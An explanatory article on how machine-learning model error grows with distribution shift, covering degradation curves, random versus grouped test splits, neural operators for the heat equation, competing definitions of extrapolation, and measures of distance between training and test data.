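# Measuring how AI model performance degrades away from the training distribution

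## What is a degradation curve, and why is one test score not enough?

A machine-learning model learns a rule from examples, and how well the rule works on new cases depends a great deal on how much they resemble those examples. A degradation curve plots this dependence. The horizontal axis shows the shift size, which measures how far the test data are from the training data, and the vertical axis shows the model's error or score at that distance. If the curve is flat, the model works about as well on unfamiliar data as on familiar data, but if it is steep, a good result on familiar data is a poor guide to performance on even slightly different data.

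The usual way of testing a model gives one point on this curve, the leftmost. Researchers set aside a random subset of their examples, train the model on the rest, and measure its error on the subset. Both sets come from the same probability distribution, called the training distribution, so the test estimates the model's in-distribution error, which is its error on new examples from that distribution. A distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the training and test data.

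The most important kind of shift here is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct output for each input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to label cartoons of them, where a cartoon cat should still be labeled a cat. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) states the condition for an input X and output y. It says that P(X) differs between training and test, while P(y | X), the probability of each output given the input, does not. If the correct outputs changed as well, a model's error would combine the effect of a learned rule that extends badly to new inputs with the effect of a rule that is out of date.

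### A curve worked by hand

Suppose the true rule is y = x², with no noise, and the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The model is a straight line fitted by least squares, which minimizes the average squared error. The line's slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x, which is (1/4 − 1/6) ÷ (1/12) = 1. The line passes through the averages, x = 1/2 and y = 1/3, so it is y = x − 1/6.

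The gap between the parabola and the line is x² − x + 1/6, which stays small inside the interval. The parabola lies 0.17 above the line at either end and 0.08 below it in the middle, and the root-mean-square error is √(1/180), or about 0.075. Testing on a random held-out fifth of the points would also give about 0.075. If the line will only be used on inputs between 0 and 1, 0.075 is the right number to report.

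The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. Here, the support and the range of the training inputs are the same interval, so extrapolation means testing outside it. (With many input variables, the support and the range can differ, and deciding what counts as extrapolation takes a formal test.) When the test input moves right to a distance d past 1, called the shift size, substituting x = 1 + d into the gap gives an error of 1/6 + d + d².

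| Test input x | Shift size d | True value | Line's prediction | Error | Error as share of true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.33 | 0.92 | 41% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.83 | 2.17 | 54% |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 2.83 | 6.17 | 69% |

The error rises from 0.075 in-distribution to 29 times that figure at x = 2 and 83 times at x = 3.

A quadratic fitted to the same data recovers x² exactly, so its error is zero at x = 3 and at x = 300, and its degradation curve is flat. Since only the model has changed, it makes little sense to ask how fast performance degrades for a task or a model alone; the curve depends on both. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) gives an example from physics. It sets up an extrapolation test on heat flow in a battery module, with three adjustable parameters, and shows that the exact temperature is a straight-line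 function of two of them. A model with the same straight-line structure could extrapolate arbitrarily far along those two parameters.

### What a random split leaves out

The same example proves that no random split can detect this problem. A second model could equal x − 1/6 up to x = 1 and x² beyond it. On every test set between 0 and 1, its predictions match the line's, so its score does too. Beyond 1, its error is zero. More test data would not distinguish the two models, because all of it would fall in the same interval.

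Random splits often make even the in-distribution estimate too optimistic, because examples tend to come in clusters of near-copies and a random split scatters each cluster across the training and test sets. Roohi (2026), in *Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems*, calls this the most common evaluation flaw in that field, which models gases too thin for the ordinary equations of fluid flow. Researchers run a dense sweep of simulations in which neighbours differ by a small step in some parameter, split them at random, and end up testing whether the model can interpolate between near-duplicates. Roohi recommends reporting two errors separately: one inside the parameter range, and one with the extreme values of each parameter held out. For Roohi's own models, the gap between the two is "routinely a factor of several".

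An average score can hide a degradation curve within an ordinary test set. *Refnd* (2026) examines models that predict how strongly peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, act against microbes. In one random-split test set, 1,494 peptides had a training neighbour whose sequence was at least 80% identical, and a small neural network's predictions for them correlated with the true values at 0.73. For the 231 peptides whose nearest training neighbour was at most 50% identical, the correlation was 0.50. The network's average correlation over ten random splits was 0.66, which mostly reflects the peptides with close training neighbours because there are many more of them.

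The common remedy is to keep groups together, so that a whole camera, hospital or laboratory falls on one side of the split. For power-outage forecasts, *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* (2026) treats the random split only as a best case and compares it with splits that hold out a whole state or a whole weather event. Scores usually fall when whole groups are held out. In *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues report that a classifier of wildlife photographs had a macro F1 (an accuracy measure that gives each species equal weight) of 47.0% without a shift and 31.0% on cameras absent from training. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes a controlled medical scenario in which the score was 93.0% when every centre contributed to both sides of the split and 76.7% when one centre at a time was held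 out. Scores for individual centres ranged from 61.0% to 89.0%, so the size of the drop depended on which centre was held out.

The ranking of the models can also change, which is a worse problem for anyone using the test to choose one. *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) compares models of solar cells on a random split and three increasingly strict grouped splits. Models based on decision trees did best on the looser splits. On the strictest split, where none of the test institutions appeared in the training data, the model with the lowest error was a neural network that uses a scientific language model to process the names of the cell's layers.

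Tests like these are still uncommon in some fields. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviewed 212 studies of models that detect and predict wear and faults in machines. Most of the evidence for generalisation came from conditions the training data already spanned. Generalisation to new conditions was "almost never targeted directly".

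But grouped splits don't provide a scale for the horizontal axis, because they don't measure how much data from one forest camera or hospital differs from data from another. Two scores therefore give two points an unknown distance apart. Physical simulations are attractive because the tester can set that distance.

### Heat in a rod

In a metal rod with insulated sides, heat flows only along the length. The temperature u(x, t) at position x and time t obeys the heat equation, ∂u/∂t = κ ∂²u/∂x², where the constant κ, the thermal diffusivity, depends on the material. This is a differential equation, which means it relates rates of change. The temperature at each point changes at a rate proportional to how sharply the temperature profile bends there, so hot spots cool and cold spots warm.

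*The 1-D Heat Equation* (Hancock, 2006) explains that predicting the rod's temperature requires the equation, an initial condition, which gives the temperature along the rod at the start, and boundary conditions, which fix what happens at the ends. Both ends might stay at 0 °C or be insulated. The temperature at an end can also change over time in a set way, as when someone heats one end by day and cools it by night. A prescribed course of outside influences like this is a scenario.

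With both ends at 0 °C, the problem has an exact solution. It splits the starting temperature profile into sine waves, and the wave with n humps fades at a rate proportional to n². For a one-metre copper rod that starts at a uniform temperature, the middle falls to 0.47 of its starting value in about 15 minutes, compared with 169 minutes for steel. The solution gives the correct answer for any starting profile, however unusual, so testers don't have to collect data. They can create a clean covariate shift by changing the starting profile by a chosen amount and holding everything else fixed. If they instead swap copper for steel, and the model's only input is the starting profile, the same input has a different correct output, so this is a distribution shift but not a covariate shift.

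Most equations of practical interest have no such formula, so engineers use a numerical solver, a program that computes an approximate solution on a grid. Solvers can be slow. Roohi estimates that a single three-dimensional simulation of a thin-gas device takes up to thousands of processor-hours, and a design study may need anywhere from a hundred to a hundred thousand runs. This is the reason for the interest in neural operators. A neural operator is a neural network that takes the solver's place by mapping one function to another, for example a starting temperature profile to a later one. *Numerical Neural Operator* (2026) describes training one by sampling initial conditions from a family with adjustable parameters, solving the equation for each, and fitting the network to the resulting pairs. The network can then predict the solution for a new initial condition from the same family. The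 main limitation is that the training covers only that family. A smaller one is that the network learns to reproduce the solver's answers, including their errors.

The usual score is the relative L2 error, ‖prediction − truth‖ ÷ ‖truth‖, where the bars mean the square root of the sum of squares over all grid points. *Learning Data-Efficient and Generalizable Neural Operators via Fundamental Physics Knowledge* (2026) calls the same quantity nRMSE. If the true temperatures at two points are 30 and 40 and the predictions are off by 3 and 4, the error is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. Predicting zero everywhere scores exactly 100%, which is a useful baseline for reading results. For scale, *Method of Manufactured Learning for Solver-free Training of Neural Operators* (2025) reports errors of 0.7%, 2.4% and 3.9% on the one-dimensional heat equation, for starting profiles built from one, two and three waves.

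Some neural operators predict only a short step ahead. To forecast an hour with a model that predicts one minute, one runs it sixty times, feeding each output back in as the next input. In this process, called a rollout, the model creates its own distribution shift. *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (2026) explains that the training loss measures error on true states, but after the first step the inputs are predicted states, so the model is working outside its training distribution wherever the two distributions differ. *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (2026) shows that a small one-step error can then grow large if the learned step is unstable when repeated.

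*From Theory to Application* (Jha, 2025) gives a real example of a degradation curve with three points. Jha trained neural networks to predict the steady temperature of a rectangular plate whose diffusivity varies from place to place. The networks were trained on random diffusivity fields, then tested on fields of the same kind, on fields with a constant added everywhere, and on fields with the constant added and the varying part doubled. The equation was the same in all three tests. For the Fourier neural operator, a popular design, the mean relative error rose from 0.6% to 13.5% to 136%, and the last figure is worse than the 100% error from predicting zero everywhere.

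On a second task, the deformation of an elastic solid, the Fourier neural operator had a slightly lower in-distribution error than another design called DeepONet, 0.028% against 0.034%. Its error was clearly higher on the shifted tests, at 25% against 18% on the first and 96% against 67% on the second, which a user could not have predicted from the in-distribution errors alone.

### Three choices behind every curve

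Drawing a degradation curve requires choosing what to vary. *Physics-Informed Laplace Neural Operator for Solving Partial Differential Equations* (2026) varies the smoothness of the initial condition in a diffusion problem. It trains models at each of ten length scales and tests each model at all ten, giving ten degradation curves per design. When the training and test scales differed, a design trained with a penalty for violating the equation had much lower errors than the design it was compared with. *One Operator to Rule Them All?* (2026) shifts the boundary values instead and finds that error rises smoothly with the shift. A model may handle unfamiliar initial conditions well but fail when the boundary values change, so testing one kind of shift does not show how the model handles the other.

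A degradation curve also depends on how distance from the training data is measured. With one input, the obvious measure is distance past the edge of the training interval. With several inputs, *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* measures shift in widths of the training range, which puts different parameters on a common scale. If training temperatures ran from 20 to 60 °C, a shift of 0.5 means 0 °C or 80 °C. But a test point with one parameter half a width outside its range gets the same shift size as a point with all three outside, and it is not obvious that the two are equally far from the training data.

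The last choice is how to score the loss, which can change the shape of the degradation curve. In the table above, the line's absolute error against the parabola grows faster and faster, without limit, while its error as a share of the true value rises more and more slowly towards 100%. Both columns describe the same line on the same test points, but a reader who saw only one could conclude that the failure accelerates or that it tapers off, depending on the column.

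## When does a test input count as extrapolation?

Researchers use "extrapolation" to mean several things. A test input may lie outside the range of some variable, outside the convex hull of the training points, or outside the support of the training distribution. It may also combine values that each occurred in training, but never together. Even in simple cases, an input can count as extrapolation under one of these definitions but not another.

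The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

For the same metal rod, a model could predict the temperature at the middle, at a fixed time, from the temperatures L and R of the two ends. The training simulations heat one end at a time, from 0 to 100 °C, while the other stays at 0 °C, so the support is two line segments. L + R never exceeds 100 in training, so it can't exceed 100 in a weighted average of training inputs either, and the hull is a triangle.

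Suppose the true answer is aL + bR + cLR. In the ordinary heat equation, the effects of the two ends add, so c = 0. If the effects interact, c is not zero. But LR is zero in every training simulation, so the training data contain no information about c. A model that learns aL + bR fits the training data perfectly and is off by cLR elsewhere.

| Test input (L, R) | Outside a range? | Outside the hull? | Outside the support? | Unseen combination? | Error |
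|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 0 | yes | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| 80, 80 | no | yes | yes | yes | 6,400c |
| 30, 30 | no | no | yes | yes | 900c |

The model is exactly right on the only input that leaves a training range, and wrong on an input inside the hull. A model whose predictions curved the wrong way above 100 °C would also be wrong on the first row. All four definitions describe where the data lie, but the error also depends on the model.

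Checking inputs against the support correctly flags the last two rows, but the support is hard to use. A normal distribution can produce any number, so no number lies outside its support, however improbable. Testers also usually have only a sample of the distribution. In practice, they estimate how densely the training points cover each region and count an input as outside when the density falls below a threshold.

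### The convex hull in high dimensions

By the usual formal definition, a test input counts as interpolation if it lies inside the training set's convex hull or on its edge, and as extrapolation otherwise. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses this definition and argues that it is useless for predicting performance.

"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" counts a test input as extrapolation if it lies outside the convex hull of the training points. Its main theorem, which comes from a 1988 result by the mathematicians Bárány and Füredi, concerns N training points and one new point drawn independently and uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As the paper states it, the probability that the new point lies in the hull tends to 1 as d grows if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below. For d = 100,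 the threshold is 2^50/100, or about 10^13 training examples. The new point comes from the same distribution as the training points, so even an ordinary in-distribution test can count as extrapolation by this definition.

Ruis (2021), in a blog post of the same title, illustrates why. A square of side 1 covers 1/9 of a square of side 3, and a cube of side 1 fills 1/27 of a cube of side 3. In 100 dimensions the fraction is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

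The theorem holds in the limit of large d, so its formula doesn't give reliable sample counts when d is small. In seven dimensions the formula gives fewer than two points, but in the simulations that Ruis reproduced, it took about 250 normally distributed points for a new point to have an even chance of landing in the hull. The figure of 10^13 is therefore, if anything, too low.

The number of training points needed for a new input to count as interpolation depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data. Photographs fill very little of the space of possible pixel values because they vary in a limited number of ways, such as lighting and pose, but this does not necessarily reduce the number of points needed. When Balestriero and colleagues used data on a one-dimensional curve that winds through d dimensions, the number still grew exponentially with d, because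 no smaller flat subspace contains a curve that bends in every direction. When they placed the data in a flat four-dimensional subspace instead, adding more dimensions around it made no difference.

They then tested three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger ones). The share of test images inside the training hull fell exponentially as they used more pixels per image, and was negligible long before they used all of them. The definition still failed when they replaced pixels with a neural network's internal features. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull when they kept 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 features from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

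| Image collection | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With random mixtures of pixels at 30 dimensions, somewhat more test images fell inside the hull on the two photograph collections (15% and 22%), so training had not moved the test images into it.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether an input lies inside the convex hull of the training data does not indicate how well a model generalises, because good image classifiers work almost entirely outside the hull. By this definition, i.i.d. test images and absurd ones both count as extrapolation. Hull membership therefore cannot serve as the horizontal axis of a degradation curve, because it is the same for almost every test point.

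### Does distance from the hull still matter?

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, had already reported that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the convex hull of the corresponding training set, and Yousefzadeh's 2020 workshop paper had reported the same for most of them. But Yousefzadeh drew a different conclusion, that researchers should ask how far outside the hull the images are.

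Classifying CIFAR-10 test images requires moderate extrapolation. The farthest test image is about 3,500 units from the training set's convex hull in pixel space, while the hull is 13,621 units across and two training images are 4,838 units apart on average. Randomly shuffling the pixels makes the distances orders of magnitude larger. Yousefzadeh therefore distinguishes moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training set from extrapolation beyond that scope, such as using a shoe classifier to find tumours in liver scans.

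The other half of the argument concerns decision boundaries, the surfaces where a classifier switches from one class to another. Training data constrain these boundaries much more inside the hull than outside it. In a two-dimensional example, Yousefzadeh trained networks of 30 neurons in three ways. All three separated the training classes perfectly, but their boundaries differed outside the hull, which is the same problem as with the line and the parabola. Since nearly all test images are outside the hull, a classifier's accuracy depends on how its boundaries happen to extend there.

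Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, moved each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest point of the convex hull of the training images. In pixel space, this cut a network's accuracy from above 90% to 33%, so being in the hull does not ensure high accuracy. The nearest point is a blend of training images, and only 27% of the blended images had the same label as the test image. In the network's last hidden layer, which describes an image with 64 numbers, 78% had the same label, and moving the images onto the hull did not change the accuracy.

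In that layer, 78.3% of test images were closer to the hull than to any decision boundary. One of the exceptions was a photograph of a bird between parallel wires, 2.14 units from the hull and 0.37 from a boundary. Editing out the wires brought it to 0.61 from the hull and 1.23 from the nearest boundary.

The two positions are compatible. Balestriero and colleagues reject a yes-or-no test, and Yousefzadeh proposes a distance, which can differ between inputs that such a test would put in the same category. The distance is therefore more promising for drawing degradation curves. However, the feature-space evidence comes from one small network on one image collection. The distance also depends on that network's features, so the same photograph would have a different distance in another model.

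### Why two or three parameters are different

The hull can still be useful for physical simulations. In two dimensions, a new point has an even chance of landing inside the hull of just ten normally distributed training points. With 1,000 training points spread at random over a square, only about 2% of new points from the same square fall outside the hull. A test point outside it is then unusual and worth reporting separately.

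The range check also flags more ordinary test points as the number of variables grows. For one continuous variable, a new value falls within the range of N earlier ones with probability (N − 1)/(N + 1). With 1,000 training points and three independent variables, about 0.6% of ordinary test points fall outside the range of at least one variable, compared with 86% when there are 1,000 independent variables.

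A neural operator takes a whole temperature profile as input, perhaps hundreds of grid values, even when only two or three parameters generated it. Suppose every starting profile is a mixture of three fixed sine waves with varying heights. All the profiles then lie in a three-dimensional subspace, so the hull is informative even when computed on the grid values. If instead each profile has one narrow hot spot and only its position varies, the average of two profiles has two half-height hot spots rather than one hot spot midway between them. A profile with a hot spot at that midpoint may therefore count as extrapolation on the grid, although its position is well inside the training range. In this case, the tester should compute the hull on the position.

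The hull check also catches some inputs that the range check misses. Engineers often vary parameters together, for example by running heavy loads only on thick beams. A heavy load on a thin beam is then within the training ranges for load and thickness but outside the hull. Neither check detects a gap in the middle of the training data, as with the rod at 30 and 30.

### Unseen combinations of familiar parts

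Combinations need their own category because a model can fail on an unusual combination even when each variable has an ordinary value. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues, 2026) presents five tests of this kind for models that predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. The training molecules contain every fragment found in the test molecules.

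In one test, the models train on alkanes, which are plain carbon chains with hydrogen attached, of two to six carbon atoms and are tested on chains of seven to thirteen. This is extrapolation in the plainest sense, because the test chains are longer than any in training, and many of the models did well. In another test, the training molecules have an acid group at one end and the test molecules have one at both ends, while the chain lengths stay the same. The energy error of MACE, generally the strongest design in the study, was about a thousand times its in-distribution error on this test. Ranking the two tests by how far their chain lengths fall outside the training range would therefore have put them in the wrong order of difficulty.

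This is probably because an atom in the middle of a long chain has much the same surroundings as one in a shorter chain. Nourollah and colleagues found that the models predicted atoms well when their local environment matched one from training. In a third test, the models trained on alcohols and aldehydes, which each contain half of the acid group, and then predicted acids. The errors were concentrated on the acid group, and the models handled the carbon chain well.

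It is debatable whether the acid test only recombines familiar parts. Nourollah and colleagues concede that in the reverse test the two halves differ physically when they are apart, so some of the shift is new chemistry. Whether a combination consists of familiar parts depends on how we divide things into parts, and that division may not match how nature works. The study's labels also depend on which training data we consider, because a molecule can be missing from the data used to fine-tune a model while resembling much of its pretraining data.

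### Held-out elements that turned out to be interpolation

Materials science offers the opposite case, where most tests that sound like extrapolation are not. In the standard reference, *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests on three databases of roughly 76,000, 146,000 and a million entries. Each test held out one group of materials from training and tested on it. The group might be all compounds containing a given element, all those with any element from one row or column of the periodic table, or all crystals with a given type of symmetry.

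The main task was to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its pure elements. The models included decision trees, a graph neural network called ALIGNN, and a language model that read text descriptions of crystals. Li and colleagues scored them with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

The models mostly did well on compounds containing an element missing from their training data, although one would expect a model trained without magnesium compounds, for example, to do badly on them. On the 146,000-entry database, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that removed one element, and XGBoost, a simpler model that uses decision trees, did so in 68%. Tests that removed a whole symmetry class were even easier, and ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for every space group (the finest of the symmetry classes). The hard cases were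 hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, but even there the errors were partly systematic. ALIGNN's predictions for oxygen compounds were too high, but they correlated with the true values at 0.9.

To explain the pattern, Li and colleagues used UMAP to turn each model's internal descriptions of the materials into a two-dimensional map, then measured how densely the training data covered each test point.

| Removed from training | Test data in well-covered regions |
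|---|---|
| Row 5 of the periodic table | 93% |
| Materials with five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

The covered 13% of hydrogen compounds had an R² of 0.8 and the few covered oxygen compounds scored above 0.9, while the rest scored roughly 0. Most of these models describe an element by attributes such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so an element missing from the training data falls among its neighbours and the model interpolates. Holding out a class of crystal symmetry is even less likely to force extrapolation, since a slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one of another class.

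The effect of more training data also depended on this distinction. Error on materials with five or more elements fell steadily as the training set grew, but error on hydrogen compounds in the largest database rose fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million examples.

"Interpolation" here means closeness to training data on a two-dimensional map, so the criterion is density rather than the convex hull. The map may be misleading. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight methods of this kind to the corners of a high-dimensional cube, and many corners looked surrounded in the resulting pictures even though each lies outside the convex hull of the others. UMAP, which produced Li and colleagues' map, was not among the eight but does a similar job. Li and colleagues' reading is still credible because coverage on the map predicted error within a single test, though only on average.

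### What later studies changed

The same held-out compounds can be near the training data for one model and far from it for another, depending on how the model's input describes each element. In *Element priors and target support shape chemical transfer in materials graph networks*, Zhao and Li (2026) varied this description while keeping the tests and the network fixed. With oxygen missing from training, the average error was 2.83 eV per atom when each element had only an arbitrary label, 0.75 when the input grouped elements by their chemical properties, and 0.92 when all elements had the same blank description. The arbitrary labels were therefore much worse than no information about the elements.

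Putting just two of the missing compounds back into the training set cut the error for hydrogen and fluorine by more than 75%, and putting ten back brought the error for all six tested elements below 0.2 eV per atom. A few stray examples would therefore turn a hard extrapolation test into an easy one, and ten would be easy to miss among 100,000 structures.

Xiao and Tadano (2026), in *Materials representations organize transferable supervision for chemical extrapolation*, found that compounds containing an element held out of training vary in difficulty. Compounds with only a little of the element were nearly as easy as ordinary test data for most models, and accuracy generally fell as the element's share of the atoms rose. That share could be used to measure the size of the distribution shift.

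They also tested the interpolation explanation directly. For each missing element, they ranked the other elements by how similar their behavior was to that element's in a pretrained model's description of compounds. They then removed compounds containing the top six from training as well, keeping the training set at 10,000. On the largest database, this raised the error by 100 to 110 meV per atom, while removing the elements ranked 11th to 16th changed it by less than 5 meV. The models had been relying on a few similar elements, which strongly supports Li and colleagues' interpretation.

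Some researchers have responded by splitting the data by the material's description instead of its name. *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) groups materials into 50 clusters by their electronic structure and holds out one cluster at a time. *Known Unknowns* (2025) argues that even this often reduces to interpolation, and looks instead at outputs, testing whether a model can predict property values beyond any in its training data.

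A test input can also count as extrapolation when its true output lies outside the range of outputs in the training data, and this can be a harder test than unfamiliar inputs. For one method, *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) reports a typical error of 0.055 eV per atom on a random split, 0.099 on unseen host structures and 0.205 on extreme formation energies. However, nobody can check whether a new material is outside the training range until they know its true value.

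### What a paper should state

A paper that calls a test extrapolation should name the variables whose test values fall outside the training data and explain how the model's input encodes them. Saying only that oxygen was absent from the training data is not enough if the encoding alone can change the error nearly fourfold. The paper should also specify which training data the claim refers to, including any pretraining data, and give the criterion and threshold for counting test data as outside it.

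An evaluation should then report what share of the test inputs meet its criterion for extrapolation, with separate errors for the inputs that meet it and the rest. Li and colleagues' oxygen test is a nearly ideal example. It reports that 87% of the oxygen compounds lay below a stated density of training data on the map. R² was near 0 for these compounds and above 0.9 for the others.

The share of shifted test points that fall outside the training region should be reported with the same share for an ordinary random test set. The criterion distinguishes the two sets if 2% of random points and 87% of shifted ones fall outside, but not if both figures are 100%, as with the convex hull of CIFAR images.

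## How is the distance between training and test data measured?

The share of test points outside the training region doesn't show how far outside it they are. The shift size on a degradation curve has to measure that distance. Researchers measure it in several ways, and two of these can give different answers about which of two test sets is farther from the training data.

### Distance along a controlled parameter

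In a simulation, the simplest measure of shift is d = test value − training value, calculated for whichever quantity the tester changed. If simulated rods all start at 50 °C in the training data and at 70 °C in the test data, the shift is 20 °C.

A neural operator's input is a whole function, which can change in endless ways, so researchers have to choose which number to measure distance by. *Generalizability of local neural operator* (2025) uses the amplitude or the frequency of the input function. If distance is measured by amplitude, a smooth wave and a jagged one of the same height count as equally far from the training data.

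A single offset is also not enough when two parameters change. In Jha's elastic-solid task, one parameter scaled the varying part of the random material field and another set its constant part. Between the first shifted test and the second, the scale rose from 100 to 1,000 while the constant fell from 1,500 to 1,000. Jha reasonably treats the second test as more distant, but neither offset measures how much more distant it is.

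When the training data cover a range, testers often report how far a test point lies beyond it as a percentage of either the range's width or its highest value. If training temperatures run from 20 to 60 °C, a test at 80 °C is beyond the range by 50% of its width but 33% of its highest value. In kelvins, the 33% falls to 6% because the highest value becomes 333, while the 50% does not change. The width is therefore the better denominator when a quantity's zero point is arbitrary. Like the range check, both percentages miss gaps inside the range.

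### Distance to the nearest training example

Photographs and text have no controlled parameter, but a tester can still measure how far each test input lies from the closest training input. Averaging over the k closest makes the result less sensitive to one stray example. For models that look for security flaws in software, *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) uses

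d(x) = 1 − (1/k) Σ cos(E(x), E(nᵢ)),

where n₁ to nₖ are the nearest training examples and E(x) is the embedding of x, the list of numbers that represents it inside a neural network. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The study sorts the test cases into ten equal groups by distance and measures accuracy in each, which gives a ten-point degradation curve from a single test set.

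In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) compared distance from the training set with membership of its convex hull as predictors of correct classification. The study trained small image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then measured how far each test image was from its nearest training image, both in the network's last hidden layer (128 numbers per image) and in a version compressed to 16 numbers. The closer a test image was to the training set, the more likely the network was to classify it correctly. About half of the test images lay inside the hull in the compressed version, which allowed a fair comparison. Distance was the main predictor of a correct answer, and hull membership had no reliable effect. The effect of distance was stronger in more accurate networks. Some versions of the distance did not fit this pattern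 for the simplest networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly overall.

Later work on other tasks mostly agrees. *MIST* (2025) presents a network that estimates how strongly two variables depend on each other. The average distance from a test input to its nearest training examples predicted the network's error better than distance to the centre of the training data, and better than Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the centre in standard deviations. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) finds that when models write programs for unfamiliar problems, the problems they solve lie closer to the training data than the ones they fail.

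Distances to the nearest training example are not comparable between training sets of different sizes, because they shrink as training data is added. With 1,000 training points from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a test point at 0 lies about 0.001 from its nearest neighbour, and a test point at 3 lies about 0.1 away. With 100,000 training points from the same distribution, both distances are about a hundred times smaller.

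An input can also be far from the training data even though those data contain its answer. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) tests a law that repeats with a fixed period, using training inputs that cover 61% of one period. Of the test inputs beyond the training range, 56.3% fell at points in the cycle that the training data had covered, so a model that had learned the repeating law could answer them exactly. These inputs were farther from the training data on average (1.16) than the other test inputs beyond the range (0.82). An ensemble of six neural networks failed equally on both groups.

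### Distances between whole distributions

Other measures compare all the training data with all the test data and return one number per test set. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other by the most efficient route. *VoMP* (2025) gives the formula

W₂ = (inf ∫ ‖x − y‖² dγ(x, y))^½,

where γ is a plan that pairs training points x with test points y, and inf means the lowest value any plan can reach. With one variable and two samples of equal size, the best plan is to sort both samples and pair them rank by rank.

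For normal distributions this leads to a simple formula. If z is a training point from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its partner in a test distribution with mean m and standard deviation s is m + sz. The gap is m + (s − 1)z, and its mean square is m² + (s − 1)². In general,

W₂² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)².

With many variables, the means become vectors m₁ and m₂, and the spreads become covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂. The formula is then W₂² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₂^½ Σ₁ Σ₂^½)^½), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

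The Wasserstein distance is appealing partly because it can be used to bound the error on the test distribution. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) describes the typical guarantee: if neither the true function nor the model changes too steeply, this error is at most the in-distribution error plus a penalty that grows with the distance. The guarantee is often far too pessimistic. Adcock and colleagues trained one network on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and a Fourier neural operator on fluid flow. The Wasserstein distances were large, but the error on the shifted tests kept falling as the training sets grew, which a fixed penalty cannot explain.

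Estimating the distance in many dimensions takes a lot of data. Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, avoid this by computing the distance for one feature at a time and averaging the results, but the average doesn't reflect how features combine. In the earlier rod example, the training simulations heat one end at a time. If half the test simulations heat both ends to the same temperature and half leave both cold, each end on its own can have exactly the same distribution as in training. The averaged distance is then zero, although every heated test case is a combination that never appears in training.

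Energy distance needs only the average distances between pairs of points. If X and X′ are random training points and Y and Y′ are random test points, and 𝔼 means the average, it is

2𝔼‖X − Y‖ − 𝔼‖X − X′‖ − 𝔼‖Y − Y′‖.

This distance equals zero only if the two distributions are identical, as *A Standardized Framework For Evaluating Gene Expression Generative Models* (2026) notes. Some software returns the square root of the distance, so a paper should state which version it uses.

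Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) has the same structure but replaces distances with similarities:

MMD² = 𝔼k(X, X′) + 𝔼k(Y, Y′) − 2𝔼k(X, Y).

The similarity k, called the kernel, is usually exp(−‖x − y‖² ÷ 2ℓ²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The tester chooses the width ℓ. A common choice is the median distance between pairs of points. *Measure-to-measure Regression with Transformers* (2026) instead averages the results over six widths. *Distribution-Conditioned Transport* (2026) points out that energy distance is the special case k(x, y) = −‖x − y‖. This kernel has no width to choose.

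A tester can also measure the distance by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. If the classifier mislabels a fraction ε of new examples, drawn equally from the two sets, the proxy A-distance is 2(1 − 2ε). It is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 when it is always right. This method works with many variables and does not require estimating either distribution. But once the classifier is always right, the measured distance stays at 2 even if the test data moves farther away.

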